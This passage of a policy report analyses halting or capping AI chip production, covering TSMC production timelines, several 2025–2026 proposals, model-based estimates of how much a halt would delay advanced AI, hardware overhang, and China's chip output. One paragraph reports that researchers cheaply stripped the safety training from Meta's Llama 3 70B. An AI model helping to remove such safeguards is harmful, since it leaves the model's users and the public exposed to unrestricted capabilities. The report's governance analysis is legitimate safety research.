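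The times in this table are rough estimates that combine the production times given earlier with the experience in Austin. They assume that memory and packaging are available again when the halt ends.

| What TSMC does | When new accelerators stop shipping | How long until they ship again after the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses new AI designs | When customers no longer want the existing ones | No interruption for existing designs; new ones still need samples and a production run |
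| Starts no new AI wafers but finishes the rest | After about 23 weeks | About 23 weeks |
| Scraps unfinished AI wafers | After about 10 weeks | About 23 weeks |
| Finishes AI wafers but stores the dies | After about 10 weeks | About 10 weeks |
| Gives the lines to other chips | As for the wafers above | About 23 weeks, plus the time to complete or cancel the other orders |
| Leaves the lines idle but keeps staff and machines ready | As for the wafers above | About 23 weeks, plus up to six weeks to restart the machines |
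| Dismisses staff and removes machines | As for the wafers above | Probably years |

TSMC would have little reason to keep idle lines ready at its own expense, so a government that wanted to be able to restart production within months would probably have to pay for the staff and upkeep.

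## Proposals to halt or cap AI chip production

So far, governments have only made TSMC cut off particular customers. Three proposals from 2025 and 2026 would restrict AI chip production for everyone. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would let factories keep making AI chips under international inspection. Itay Knaan Harpaz's *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026) calls for a halt to new accelerators. David Krueger's *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026) would also get rid of existing chips and the factories that make them. Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill in the US Congress, would instead stop data center construction.

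| Proposal | New AI chips | Installed AI chips | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Allowed if inspectors can track them; yearly cap possible | Keep running under monitoring | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| Knaan Harpaz | Halted | Keep running | Governments, through export controls and agreements on chip fabrication |
| Krueger | Halted, with factories dismantled | Removed | States, under an international agreement |
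| Sanders | Allowed, but with few places to install them | Keep running | US departments of Energy and Commerce |

### The MIRI draft: inspection before prohibition

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would give its coalition a technical body to run inspections. Under Article VI, the coalition would track each AI chip from the fabs that make its processor and memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, to a declared data center. Where tracking is impossible or not yet in place, production would stop until the technical body approved the arrangements.

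The United States and China would each have a veto over the technical body, so either could keep an untracked factory closed by blocking its approval. The draft also allows a yearly limit on AI chip production if both countries agree.

Such a limit is meant to prevent a country from building up so much capacity that it could leave the agreement and quickly train a dangerous model. It would leave room to replace aging chips and expand modestly. The draft gives no number, but a cap tied strictly to replacement would start out close to a ban and loosen considerably within a few years. Suppose chips last five years and output, measured in computing power, has grown 2.6-fold every year. The chips due for replacement in 2027 would then be those made in 2022, equal to about 2 percent of 2026's output (1 ÷ 2.6⁴). By 2031, when the chips made in 2026 wear out, the same rule would allow as much production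 as in 2026.

Scher and colleagues considered a complete ban on new AI chips, which would reduce the risk of chips going missing on the way to data centers. But the world would lose the use of those chips outside AI research and development, and inspectors would still have to visit fabs to check that they had closed or were making only other chips. The draft therefore keeps a ban as a fallback in case tracking fails or smuggling can't be controlled.

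Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares a related plan for chips with American rules on drugs such as Xanax and Adderall. Makers of these drugs have to register and admit inspectors, yet a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14. The comparison holds for tracking chips from the factory to the data center. After that, inspectors would also have to find out what the chips compute, which is much harder than counting pills.

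The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Member states could normally sell AI chips to each other, but each sale of equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. This is because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can make new ones for much longer. Without this rule, a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then leave. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor equipment, which would give them a reason to join.

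This rule could affect production more than the optional cap. China could block ASML's deliveries to Intel, and the United States could block deliveries to SMIC. If each blocked the other's orders, chipmakers would have only the machines they already had. The draft also restricts research into better AI chips and better ways to make them. Otherwise, designers could partly get around a limit on the number of chips by making each one faster.

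Any such agreement has to cover TSMC, which is based in Taiwan, but China does not recognize Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Knaan Harpaz: no new accelerators

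Knaan Harpaz, a technology executive, bases his argument on models whose weights anyone can download. He cites estimates that these models trail the best ones by three to 15 months. Users can also remove the models' safety training. Researchers did this to Meta's Llama 3 70B in under an hour on a single GPU, for less than $2.50. Even perfect safety work at the leading labs would therefore protect people only until an open model caught up.

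He sees no way to control the spread of data and algorithms and thinks data centers are too easy to hide. A leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion and depends on machines from ASML, so he considers chip production the one stage that governments could stop. He wants them to act soon because he expects a halt to become more expensive every year as the economy comes to depend on AI spending. One reader doubted that the pressure to continue was growing, since the public was becoming more worried about wages.

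Existing chips would keep running under his plan, but he argues that a halt would still stop training runs from growing, make it hard for open-source developers to catch up and strengthen governments' position in negotiations. Governments could let production resume in small steps to avoid a sudden jump when the halt ended.

The first of these benefits is doubtful. By Patel's estimates, the main training run for Anthropic's Mythos model would use only a small part of the company's current capacity. Anthropic could train far larger models without buying another chip if it diverted capacity from other uses. The halt would also not affect open models already downloaded or the cheap methods for removing their safeguards. It would help with future open models only if nobody trained a dangerous one on installed chips. Knaan Harpaz acknowledges that existing chips may be enough for dangerous training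 runs, and that better algorithms could make the halt irrelevant.

He would enforce the halt through export controls on EUV machines and agreements on chip fabrication. The export controls would achieve little by themselves, because hundreds of installed machines could keep printing chips for years. The halt would therefore depend mostly on the agreements, which he does not describe. He also limits the halt to accelerators meant for training clusters in data centers. But the same accelerators can train models and serve users, and a foundry cannot know how they will be used. Governments would have to stop production of all of them or accept a large loophole.

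An older post, *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, drew the objection that any company that kept making them would profit enormously. A government order avoids this problem among the companies it binds, but the problem remains with China. Knaan Harpaz expects China to be interested in a freeze because it is two or three generations behind in AI chips and a freeze would keep it from falling further behind. But a freeze would also preserve the large American lead in installed chips. If China refused, he writes, confrontation might be justified, including military confrontation.

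A reader asked how hard it would be to hide training spread over several sites. Knaan Harpaz replied that he wanted to stop chip production because he did not believe anyone could verify limits on software or computing power.

The halt he proposes could last indefinitely. One of his tentative conditions for ending it is a method of making safety training hard to remove from model weights, and he says elsewhere in the post that nobody knows such a method or even a promising way to look for one.

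### Krueger: dismantling chips and factories

Krueger, an AI researcher, wants to get rid of advanced AI chips. Governments would buy out the companies that make them and pay people who hand over chips the authorities did not know about, perhaps well above the market price. A high price would bring in more hidden chips, but it could also reward anyone still making them. He thinks an agreement between the United States and China might persuade most other countries to follow, and sees the United States as the main obstacle because it has the most to give up.

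He expects that governments may otherwise watch their citizens ever more closely if dangerous AI gradually becomes cheaper to build, or bomb data centers and risk a world war if a disaster comes suddenly. He would remove the hardware early so that governments would not have to resort to either. His plan would still involve some surveillance, mainly of people who had worked in the chip industry, to stop them from secretly starting again.

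Readers questioned how far Krueger's plan would go. One asked whether he meant to close TSMC entirely, since he seemed to expect phones and laptops to remain on sale. Others disagreed about whether the plan would spare the ordinary computing that hospitals and banks depend on. Krueger argues that people would mainly lose AI, because phones and laptops have improved little in recent years.

That line is hard to draw because phone processors and AI accelerators are made in the same factories. Scrapping every EUV machine would end production of today's best phone chips but leave older fabs able to make accelerators like Nvidia's A100. To stop those too, governments would have to close more fabs, including many that make ordinary chips. Krueger concedes that the plan gets harder as it covers older technology.

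Another reader pointed out that a war was already destroying data centers and asked whether Krueger welcomed that. His post presents an international agreement as a way to avoid such attacks.

Scher and colleagues agree that destroying chips and factories has a clear advantage, because a country that wanted to build a dangerous AI would first have to rebuild the industry, which might take a decade or more and would be hard to hide. They still prefer to keep existing chips in use because they believe inspectors could detect forbidden training. The two proposals therefore differ mainly over how far inspection can be trusted. If inspectors could not tell what chips were being used for, the MIRI draft would require their owners to switch them off, which is closer to Krueger's plan.

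### Stopping data centers instead

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill on March 25, 2026 that would immediately stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers in the United States, including projects already under way. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.

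Congress would have to pass further laws to end the moratorium. Those laws would protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, share the industry's wealth with the public and require the government to approve AI products before release. They would also let local communities reject new data centers, which could not raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment.

The bill would also require the Commerce Department to ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centers, or for training and running AI models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country could meet that standard, so the ban would at first apply almost everywhere. It would also cover re-exports, so the department might be able to use the foreign direct product rule to block TSMC's chip shipments from Taiwan to third countries.

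Together, these two parts could work much like a production halt. TSMC could keep making accelerators, but most of its customers would have nowhere to install them. However, American companies could still buy chips and store them for later, and China could keep expanding with chips from Huawei. The bill does not restrict chipmaking machines, and it leaves open whether replacing old chips with faster ones counts as an upgrade.

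When Sanders introduced the bill, most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Democratic Senator John Fetterman said he would not help hand the lead in AI to China. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that a moratorium would limit internet capacity and eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs.

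The bill's prospects improved after the November elections, in which Democrats won control of both chambers. On November 17 a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass it, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Republican Senator Josh Hawley has also called for a moratorium. But President Trump's administration promotes data centers, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

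Supporters also have different reasons. Sanders cites the danger that AI could escape human control, and Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. At the November event, Representative Chellie Pingree talked about energy prices, pollution and strain on the power grid instead. In Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), the economist Matt Hasan calls a national moratorium "blunt and economically costly" and would rather make developers pay for the power infrastructure they need. That requirement might satisfy many of the moratorium's supporters, but it would not slow AI much if the companies could afford it.

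### How many proposals include production caps

Even proposals for international controls on AI rarely include limits on chip production. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals. Only two included production caps: the draft by Scher and colleagues and a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

| Measure | Proposals that include it, out of eight |
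|---|---|
| Inspectors at data centers | 7 |
| Registry of where chips are | 7 |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 |
| Export controls on AI chips | 3 |
| Caps on chip production | 2 |
| Export controls on chipmaking equipment | 2 |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates how unpopular caps are. Four of the eight works mainly study how to check compliance, which gives little reason to recommend a particular limit on production. The other four propose their own agreements, and two of those include caps. The comparison also depends on what the paper counts as a measure. For example, it does not list chip factory inspections among Scher and colleagues' measures, although their draft would have the coalition monitor those factories.

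Koopmanschap and Barten treat a production halt as a last resort. They think tracking would normally be enough to bring every new AI chip under control, and that governments could close the few factories involved if it failed. They assess only whether this is technically possible and leave aside the legal and commercial obstacles.

### Should a halt target labs or fabs?

During a production halt, labs could keep improving their models with installed chips and better algorithms. Only rules for labs and their researchers would prevent that. Such rules would also leave new chips available to weather services, hospitals and others who use them for different work. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so restricting their research would directly affect relatively few people.

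AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a plan, called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay AI far smarter than people until 2040, mainly by slowing progress in AI software while the world keeps adding computing power. One reader objected that researchers could still publish an algorithm that makes such an AI possible on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict what researchers share. Someone defending the plan replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

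The case for targeting fabs is that governments can check them more easily than labs, and that a fab takes months to restart. A production halt would also limit labs that nobody knows about, as long as they needed new chips.

*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that controls on production would come too late if very powerful AI is only a few years away. After a discussion with readers, its author conceded that export controls on chips would probably matter. Export controls can change who receives chips from existing factories, while most policies to expand or move production take years to take effect. Halting production at existing factories would work faster, but labs would keep the chips they already had.

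In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant proposed reversing Plan A's priorities, so that governments would severely restrict the supply of chips but let research on algorithms continue. The participant thought this could often put off AI far smarter than people for decades. Officials would not have to decide which ideas researchers may pursue.

There is also a case for restricting both chips and software. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares computing power that accumulates during a software pause to dry wood stacked near a fire. If the agreement broke down, labs could use all that computing power at once, and AI would advance much faster than if the extra chips had never been built. Limiting chips as well would reduce the stockpile. If governments limited only chips, better algorithms would gradually make up for the shortage, which is why Scher and colleagues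 propose restricting both.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using access to chips to make labs comply with regulation. A company could assemble a large cluster only if it accepted government oversight of its training runs. A country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for labs. Belfield argues that this should be easier to enforce than controls on nuclear equipment. Each type of controlled nuclear good has six to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many stages of the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

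A plan that rewards cooperation with new chips would not work under a complete production halt. Governments could offer a cooperating lab or country only permission to keep using the chips it already had. A cap would preserve the reward and make each new chip more valuable, but governments would have to agree on who gets the chips.

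## How far a production halt would slow AI

A production halt would stop the supply of new AI chips but leave existing ones in place, so its effect depends on how much of AI's progress comes from adding chips. Estimates differ widely. In one model, ending the growth of computing power at the start of 2027 delays a major milestone by nine years, while ending it two years later causes a delay of only one year.

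### How fast computing power is growing

Epoch AI measures the growth of the stock, of quarterly sales and of the capacity to run AI agents. The rates differ considerably.

| What grows | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Peak computing power of all AI chips sold so far (stock) | 2.6-fold | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
| Peak computing power of the chips sold each quarter (flow) | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
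| Capacity of all AI chips sold so far to run agents | 4.6-fold | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 |

Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when buyers rushed to get Nvidia's H100. Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but Epoch AI could not rule out that the change was due to chance. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026, so there may also have been a lull between chip generations. Google's supply was still growing fast. Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second.

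By the end of 2025, 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold. If that stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach 52 million at the end of 2026. Adding up quarterly sales that grow 2.5-fold a year gives 49 million. A reasonable estimate is about 50 million, with perhaps 40 million in operation if installation takes three months.

Capacity to run agents has grown faster because it depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips, which have improved more than peak speed in newer chips. Epoch AI estimates how many requests a chip could handle at once if each came with a history of 262,000 tokens (pieces of words). By this calculation, one GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, can do the work of eight H200s, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a Russian account of the study. When Epoch AI tested the GB300 with a real model, Kimi K3,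 the chip handled about half as many requests as predicted.

Epoch AI expects this growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and total capacity cannot keep growing faster than the additions to it. The next step, from the GB300 to Rubin, should bring a 2.2-fold gain per chip. Even so, a halt would currently deprive labs of a larger share of their future capacity to run agents than of their future raw computing power.

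### What labs would have left

The stock would keep growing for a while after a halt began, because manufacturers could finish the chips already in production. If the stock grows by a factor g each year, and the last chips take L weeks to finish, they add:

added share of the stock = g^(L/52) − 1

With g = 2.6 and the production times given earlier, the result depends strongly on how much unfinished work the halt allows.

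| What the halt allows | Weeks of further shipments | Added to the stock |
|---|---|---|
| No more deliveries of HBM | 8 | 16% |
| No further work on wafers still in TSMC's fabs | 10 | 20% |
| TSMC finishes wafers that are at least halfway through | 16 | 34% |
| TSMC finishes every wafer it has started | 23 | 53% |

Computing power in operation would grow even more, because data centers would still be installing chips shipped before the halt. If installation takes 13 weeks and TSMC finishes every wafer it has started, L is 36 weeks, and the world's working AI compute would grow by 94 percent after TSMC started its last AI wafer.

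The loss from a halt would grow each year. Without a halt, the stock of computing power would be 2.6 times its original size after one year, 6.8 times after two and 17.6 times after three, assuming money and electricity allowed the trend to continue. With a halt, it would level off at 1.16 to 1.53 times. After one year, labs and other users would therefore have 45 to 59 percent of the computing power they would have had without a halt. That share would fall to 17 to 23 percent after two years and 7 to 9 percent after three.

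Some chips would also fail. Meta reported in 2024 that, in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs interrupted the work 148 times and faulty GPU memory 72 times. If each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9 percent of those chips a year. The true loss was probably much smaller, since operators can reset or repair many faulty chips. Even at 9 percent a year, the chips finished after the halt began would offset the losses for one and a half to four and a half years.

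Chip retirements would reduce computing capacity less than usual during a halt. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip came out a median of 3.9 years after the chip did. But developers moved on because better chips had arrived, and no better chips would arrive during a halt. Older chips might even gain value. Patel argued in March 2026 that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier, although much faster chips had come out since.

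### Getting more from the same chips

Labs could still train larger models. The main run for Anthropic's Mythos used less than 4 percent of the power the company is expected to have at the end of 2026, so a run using all of it could be at least 25 times as large. If training runs grow fivefold a year, that is about two years of growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* similarly estimates that if data center construction slowed, labs could keep scaling up their training runs for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips. But each larger run would leave fewer chips for experiments and customers.

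Labs could also move chips from serving users to research. Given how they have recently divided their computing power, OpenAI could double its research computing by turning away all its users, and Anthropic could increase its own by up to 50%. Both would lose the revenue that pays for the chips, so they would probably move only some of them.

Buying capacity from others would be more attractive. If OpenAI and Anthropic took 30 percent of the compute added in 2026, they now have about a quarter of the world's total. Renting all the rest would at most quadruple their capacity, which is roughly one year of growth at OpenAI's recent pace. Smaller AI companies and companies that use AI for other purposes would then feel the halt before the frontier labs did. Scarcity already affects prices, and hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

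Better software would free more chips. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. Epoch AI tracked the cost of answering one question from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, with models that get at least 81.25 percent right. Computing power per dollar has grown only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper hardware explains little of the fall. Most of it must come from smaller models, better software and competition between sellers. One multiple-choice test may be a poor guide to other work, but if the savings are even half as large elsewhere, labs could soon serve their current users with a fraction of the chips they use now.

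A shortage would also encourage such savings. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* expects scarce computing power to make access to the best models more expensive, push ordinary users toward smaller ones and lead companies to work harder on efficiency. Researchers now often use more computing power than they need because it saves time. With a fixed supply, they would learn more from each experiment but probably learn more slowly overall.

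AI does a growing share of AI research. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that pace it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the pace cannot last long with or without a halt. The agents run on the same chips as the experiments they help design. With a fixed stock of chips, a lab that ran more agents would have fewer left for experiments, unless it diverted some from serving customers.

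### The AI Futures Model: nine years or one

All these gains would continue for a time, but some of them depend on growing computing power. In early 2026, a developer of the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from AI Futures Project, used it to estimate how an end to that growth would affect the arrival of the "automated coder" and the time from there to superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people. The automated coder is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The developer used the assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters.

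| When computing power stops growing | Automated coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps growing | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

Models of this kind combine hardware and software in one quantity, effective compute. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains for two earlier models, it is the product of training compute and software efficiency:

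effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Research raises software efficiency, and research needs both people and experiments. The developer explained the result for 2027 with a simplified calculation:

1. Ten times the computing power for experiments gives 2.5 times the research effort. Research effort therefore grows with about the 0.4th power of computing power. If computing power grows two- to threefold a year, it raises research effort by a factor of 1.3 to 1.55.
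2. A hundred times as many human programmers would give only about twice the research effort, which the developer rounded up to three times to allow for other researchers. If staff grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year, it raises research effort by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2.
3. Computing power therefore accounts for about 70 percent of the growth in research effort: ln 1.4 ÷ (ln 1.4 + ln 1.15) ≈ 0.7.
4. Without new computing power, research effort grows at 30 percent of its former rate. Software progress slows toward the same 30 percent, but only gradually, and averages about half its normal speed over the first 12 years.
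5. Training compute stops growing as well. If it had supplied half of all progress, the remaining half now moves at half speed, so AI advances at a quarter of its former pace.

With a fourfold slowdown, a milestone about three years away would take about 12, so one expected in 2030 would arrive in 2039. Another participant in the discussion had guessed the same slowdown without the model, reasoning that about half of algorithmic progress depends on hardware growth.

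The later halt delays the milestone much less because the slowdown builds up over years. At the start of 2029, the milestone is only about 14 months away, and labs already have most of what they need to reach it, including several times as much computing power as in 2027. The halt still roughly triples the time from the automated coder to superintelligence.

A production halt in 2027 would probably delay AI by less than nine years. A few months after publishing the model, AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A halt at the start of 2027 would then come about a year and a half before the milestone, which is closer to the model's 2029 case. The calculation also assumes that labs' computing power stops growing on a fixed day. In a real halt, it could keep growing for perhaps a year while data centers installed the last chips and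 labs outbid other users.

The numbers are also very uncertain. Automating research could weaken the halt's effect, because more of the progress would come from AI labor instead of experiments. It could also strengthen the effect, because labs would have more ideas than they could test. In the model, extra coding labor can raise research effort at most 15-fold. The model's developer thought these effects might roughly cancel out, but had not shown it.

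Another participant expected a smaller slowdown, of between 1.3-fold and threefold, even if the world also stopped making ordinary processors. The participant thought the chips already installed were enough to produce AI that far exceeds people at most tasks but still fails oddly at some. If the automated coder is a little over three years away, a 1.3-fold slowdown would delay it by about one year and a threefold slowdown by more than six. The participant gave no calculation, so the range is only an informed guess, but its upper end is not far from the model's result.

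### Could AI improve itself without more chips?

The estimates differ mainly over what happens once AI systems do most AI research. If those systems can improve their own software without more chips, a halt might delay AI progress only until they take over the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists three ways a shortage of computing power could prevent such improvement. Labs need chips to test ideas, to run the AI systems that do the research and to train the improved model, and a production halt would limit all three.

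Economists describe the trade-off between chips and researchers with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It measures how easily more of one can replace the other. In a standard formula with equal weights, research output R depends on computing power C and research labor L:

R = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose a halt holds C at 1 while AI raises L from 1 to 10.

| σ | Research output with ten times the labor | Highest output with unlimited labor |
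|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | No limit |

A production halt would do little to stop AI from speeding up its own development if σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips, is 2, because extra AI researchers could make up for the missing chips. If σ is near zero, the extra researchers would have to wait for more chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated σ with two models and got opposite results. In the main model, labor substitutes well for computing power. In the other, which accounts for the growing computing needs of experiments near the frontier, σ is about zero, meaning labor can barely substitute for computing power at all. How much a halt would slow AI therefore depends heavily on whether researchers can test an idea on a small model and trust that it will work on a large one. The data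 on research computing and wages were also limited.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, also leaves the question open. It cites estimates of r, which compares the growth in AI research labor with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If r is above 1, progress speeds up by itself, and central estimates for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. But the limited data suggest that progress cannot accelerate this way if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, and nobody has established whether they must.

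If chip production halted, labs would have a fixed stock of chips, and frontier training runs could grow for only a few years. Experiments would then not need to grow either, so labs could keep running the same number at the same size and use any efficiency gains to run more. The chip shortage would therefore slow research most while labs were still trying to enlarge their models, and less once they accepted a fixed size.

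Formal models often build the answer into their assumptions. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, study METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a person. This horizon and computing power have both grown at steady rates since 2019. From this they derive that the horizon's growth must be proportional to the growth of computing power, so it would eventually stop if computing power stopped growing. But their model assumes from the start that software progress cannot sustain itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the opposite simplification. In its model, more efficient software lets the same chips do more AI research, but the model omits shortages of computing power for experiments and training that might prevent an acceleration.

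A production halt is most likely to cause a long delay if it begins well before AI can do most research. At the end of 2026, AI already writes much of the labs' code, but a halt beginning now would still deprive labs of most of the computing power they would otherwise have in two or three years. The largest uncertainty in any estimate of the delay is whether research done by AI could make up for that loss.

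### If labs pause and fabs continue

Unlike a production halt, a pause in AI development would let the stock of AI chips keep growing, because foundries would still be making them. At 2.6-fold growth per year, the world would have 6.8 times as much AI compute after two years (2.6²).

With this hardware overhang, labs could train models with 6.8 times as much computing power once the pause ended, without waiting for new chips. Research would speed up too, but by less. If ten times the computing power gives 2.5 times the research effort, 6.8 times gives about twice as much. Software would also keep improving during the pause, because companies would still look for cheaper ways to serve existing models, and this would enlarge the jump. If software efficiency rose threefold a year, which is a low estimate, effective compute could jump about 60-fold after a two-year pause (6.8 × 3²).

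Labs would have had those chips after two years even without a pause, so the overhang would not put AI ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The danger is that labs could take in months a step that would normally take much longer, and skip the intermediate models from which researchers and governments would have learned what to expect.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the AI boom as the release of an overhang. Before ChatGPT came out in 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and vast amounts of text were already digital. Production could therefore shift quickly once AI became valuable. The essay says AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, while Epoch AI's older estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year implies roughly 150-fold. Either rate is very fast,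 but the growth still took four years because companies had to build the chips and data centers, which would already exist after a pause.

One reply is that fewer people would buy chips if labs could not train better models. The labs' training and research will take an estimated 22 to 30 percent of the computing power added in 2027. The overhang depends on how far purchases fall in response:

| Chip purchases during a two-year pause | Stock at the end, compared with the start |
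|---|---|
| Continue to grow on trend | 6.8 times |
| Stay 30 percent below the trend | 5.0 times |
| Stay at the level of the year before the pause | 2.2 times |

A moderate fall in demand would therefore leave most of the overhang in place. Only a collapse in chip purchases would prevent the overhang, and purchases might collapse if investors believed the pause would last. In a discussion at AI Impacts, a research group, one reader suggested that a pause builds up little overhang in most technologies because they are limited mainly by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited mainly by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not labs pause.

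Labs and cloud companies would also rent out much of the new hardware during the pause, and customers would not want to give it back when training resumed. This would slow the jump, though a lab that expected a large lead from a new model might accept losing some customers.

Governments could also let training grow again in steps. If they allowed the largest run to double each year, labs would need about two years and nine months to use a 6.8-fold increase. This works if governments end the pause by agreement and keep checking the labs afterwards, but it fails if the pause ends because one country or lab has broken it, since the others would then have strong reason to use all their chips at once.

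The overhang is therefore a weaker objection to a pause that governments can enforce to the end than to one that might collapse. A sudden jump would also be less dangerous if two years were enough for researchers to learn how to control much more capable models. The objection is strongest against a pause long enough for chips to accumulate but too short for safety research to achieve much.

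## Chips beyond the reach of a halt

A production halt would slow AI as much as estimated above only if the supply of new AI chips stopped worldwide and governments knew where the installed ones were. China makes AI chips without TSMC, smugglers can move chips to banned buyers, and owners can hide chips from inspectors. Chinese factories now supply only about 2 to 4 percent of the world's new AI computing power, but that is enough for a very large cluster. Hidden chips are a smaller problem today but will become more serious as training needs fewer chips.

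### What China can make

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips and relies mainly on the foundry SMIC to manufacture them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Their combined computing power would equal that of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster chips, equal to 23 million H100s.

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many eight-bit operations per second as the H100, which came out in 2022. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it has to split its finest layers among several masks. Its best process fits about half as many transistors per square millimeter as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. To get better yields, Huawei built the 950 from two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, smaller than the two dies of about 665 square millimeters in its predecessor,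 the 910C. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC.

Memory is an even tighter limit. Epoch AI worked out Huawei's production from the memory it could obtain:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese memory other than HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

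Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Replacing these stacks will be difficult. At CXMT, China's largest memory maker, only 20 to 30 percent of the newest HBM works, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. The article says no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, so Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips may be too high.

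The 950PR avoids the shortage by using slower memory. The chip works well for processing a user's text but less well for generating the answer, which needs faster memory.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, told investors that the main problem until 2028 would instead be a shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*. The same article puts China's advanced capacity in 2025 at about 30,000 wafers a month. If a wafer holds 150 of the 950's dies and half of them work, it yields 37 chips, at two dies per chip. One month's capacity would then be enough for all of Huawei's 950s in 2026. Even if only 20 percent of the dies worked, two and a half months' capacity would be enough. Phone processors and other companies' AI chips need wafers too, but the calculation supports Epoch AI's view that HBM is scarcer.

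### How much output would remain without TSMC

The world's stock of AI chips will probably grow by about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of China's AI chip production, measured in computing power. If other Chinese designers depend on foreign memory to the same extent, China's share of the increase is as follows:

| What Chinese designers can use | H100-equivalents in 2026 | Share of world increase |
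|---|---|---|
| All the memory they have, including foreign stocks | 1.1 million | 3.7% |
| Chinese memory of any kind | 0.6 million | 2% |
| Chinese HBM only | 0.15 million | 0.5% |

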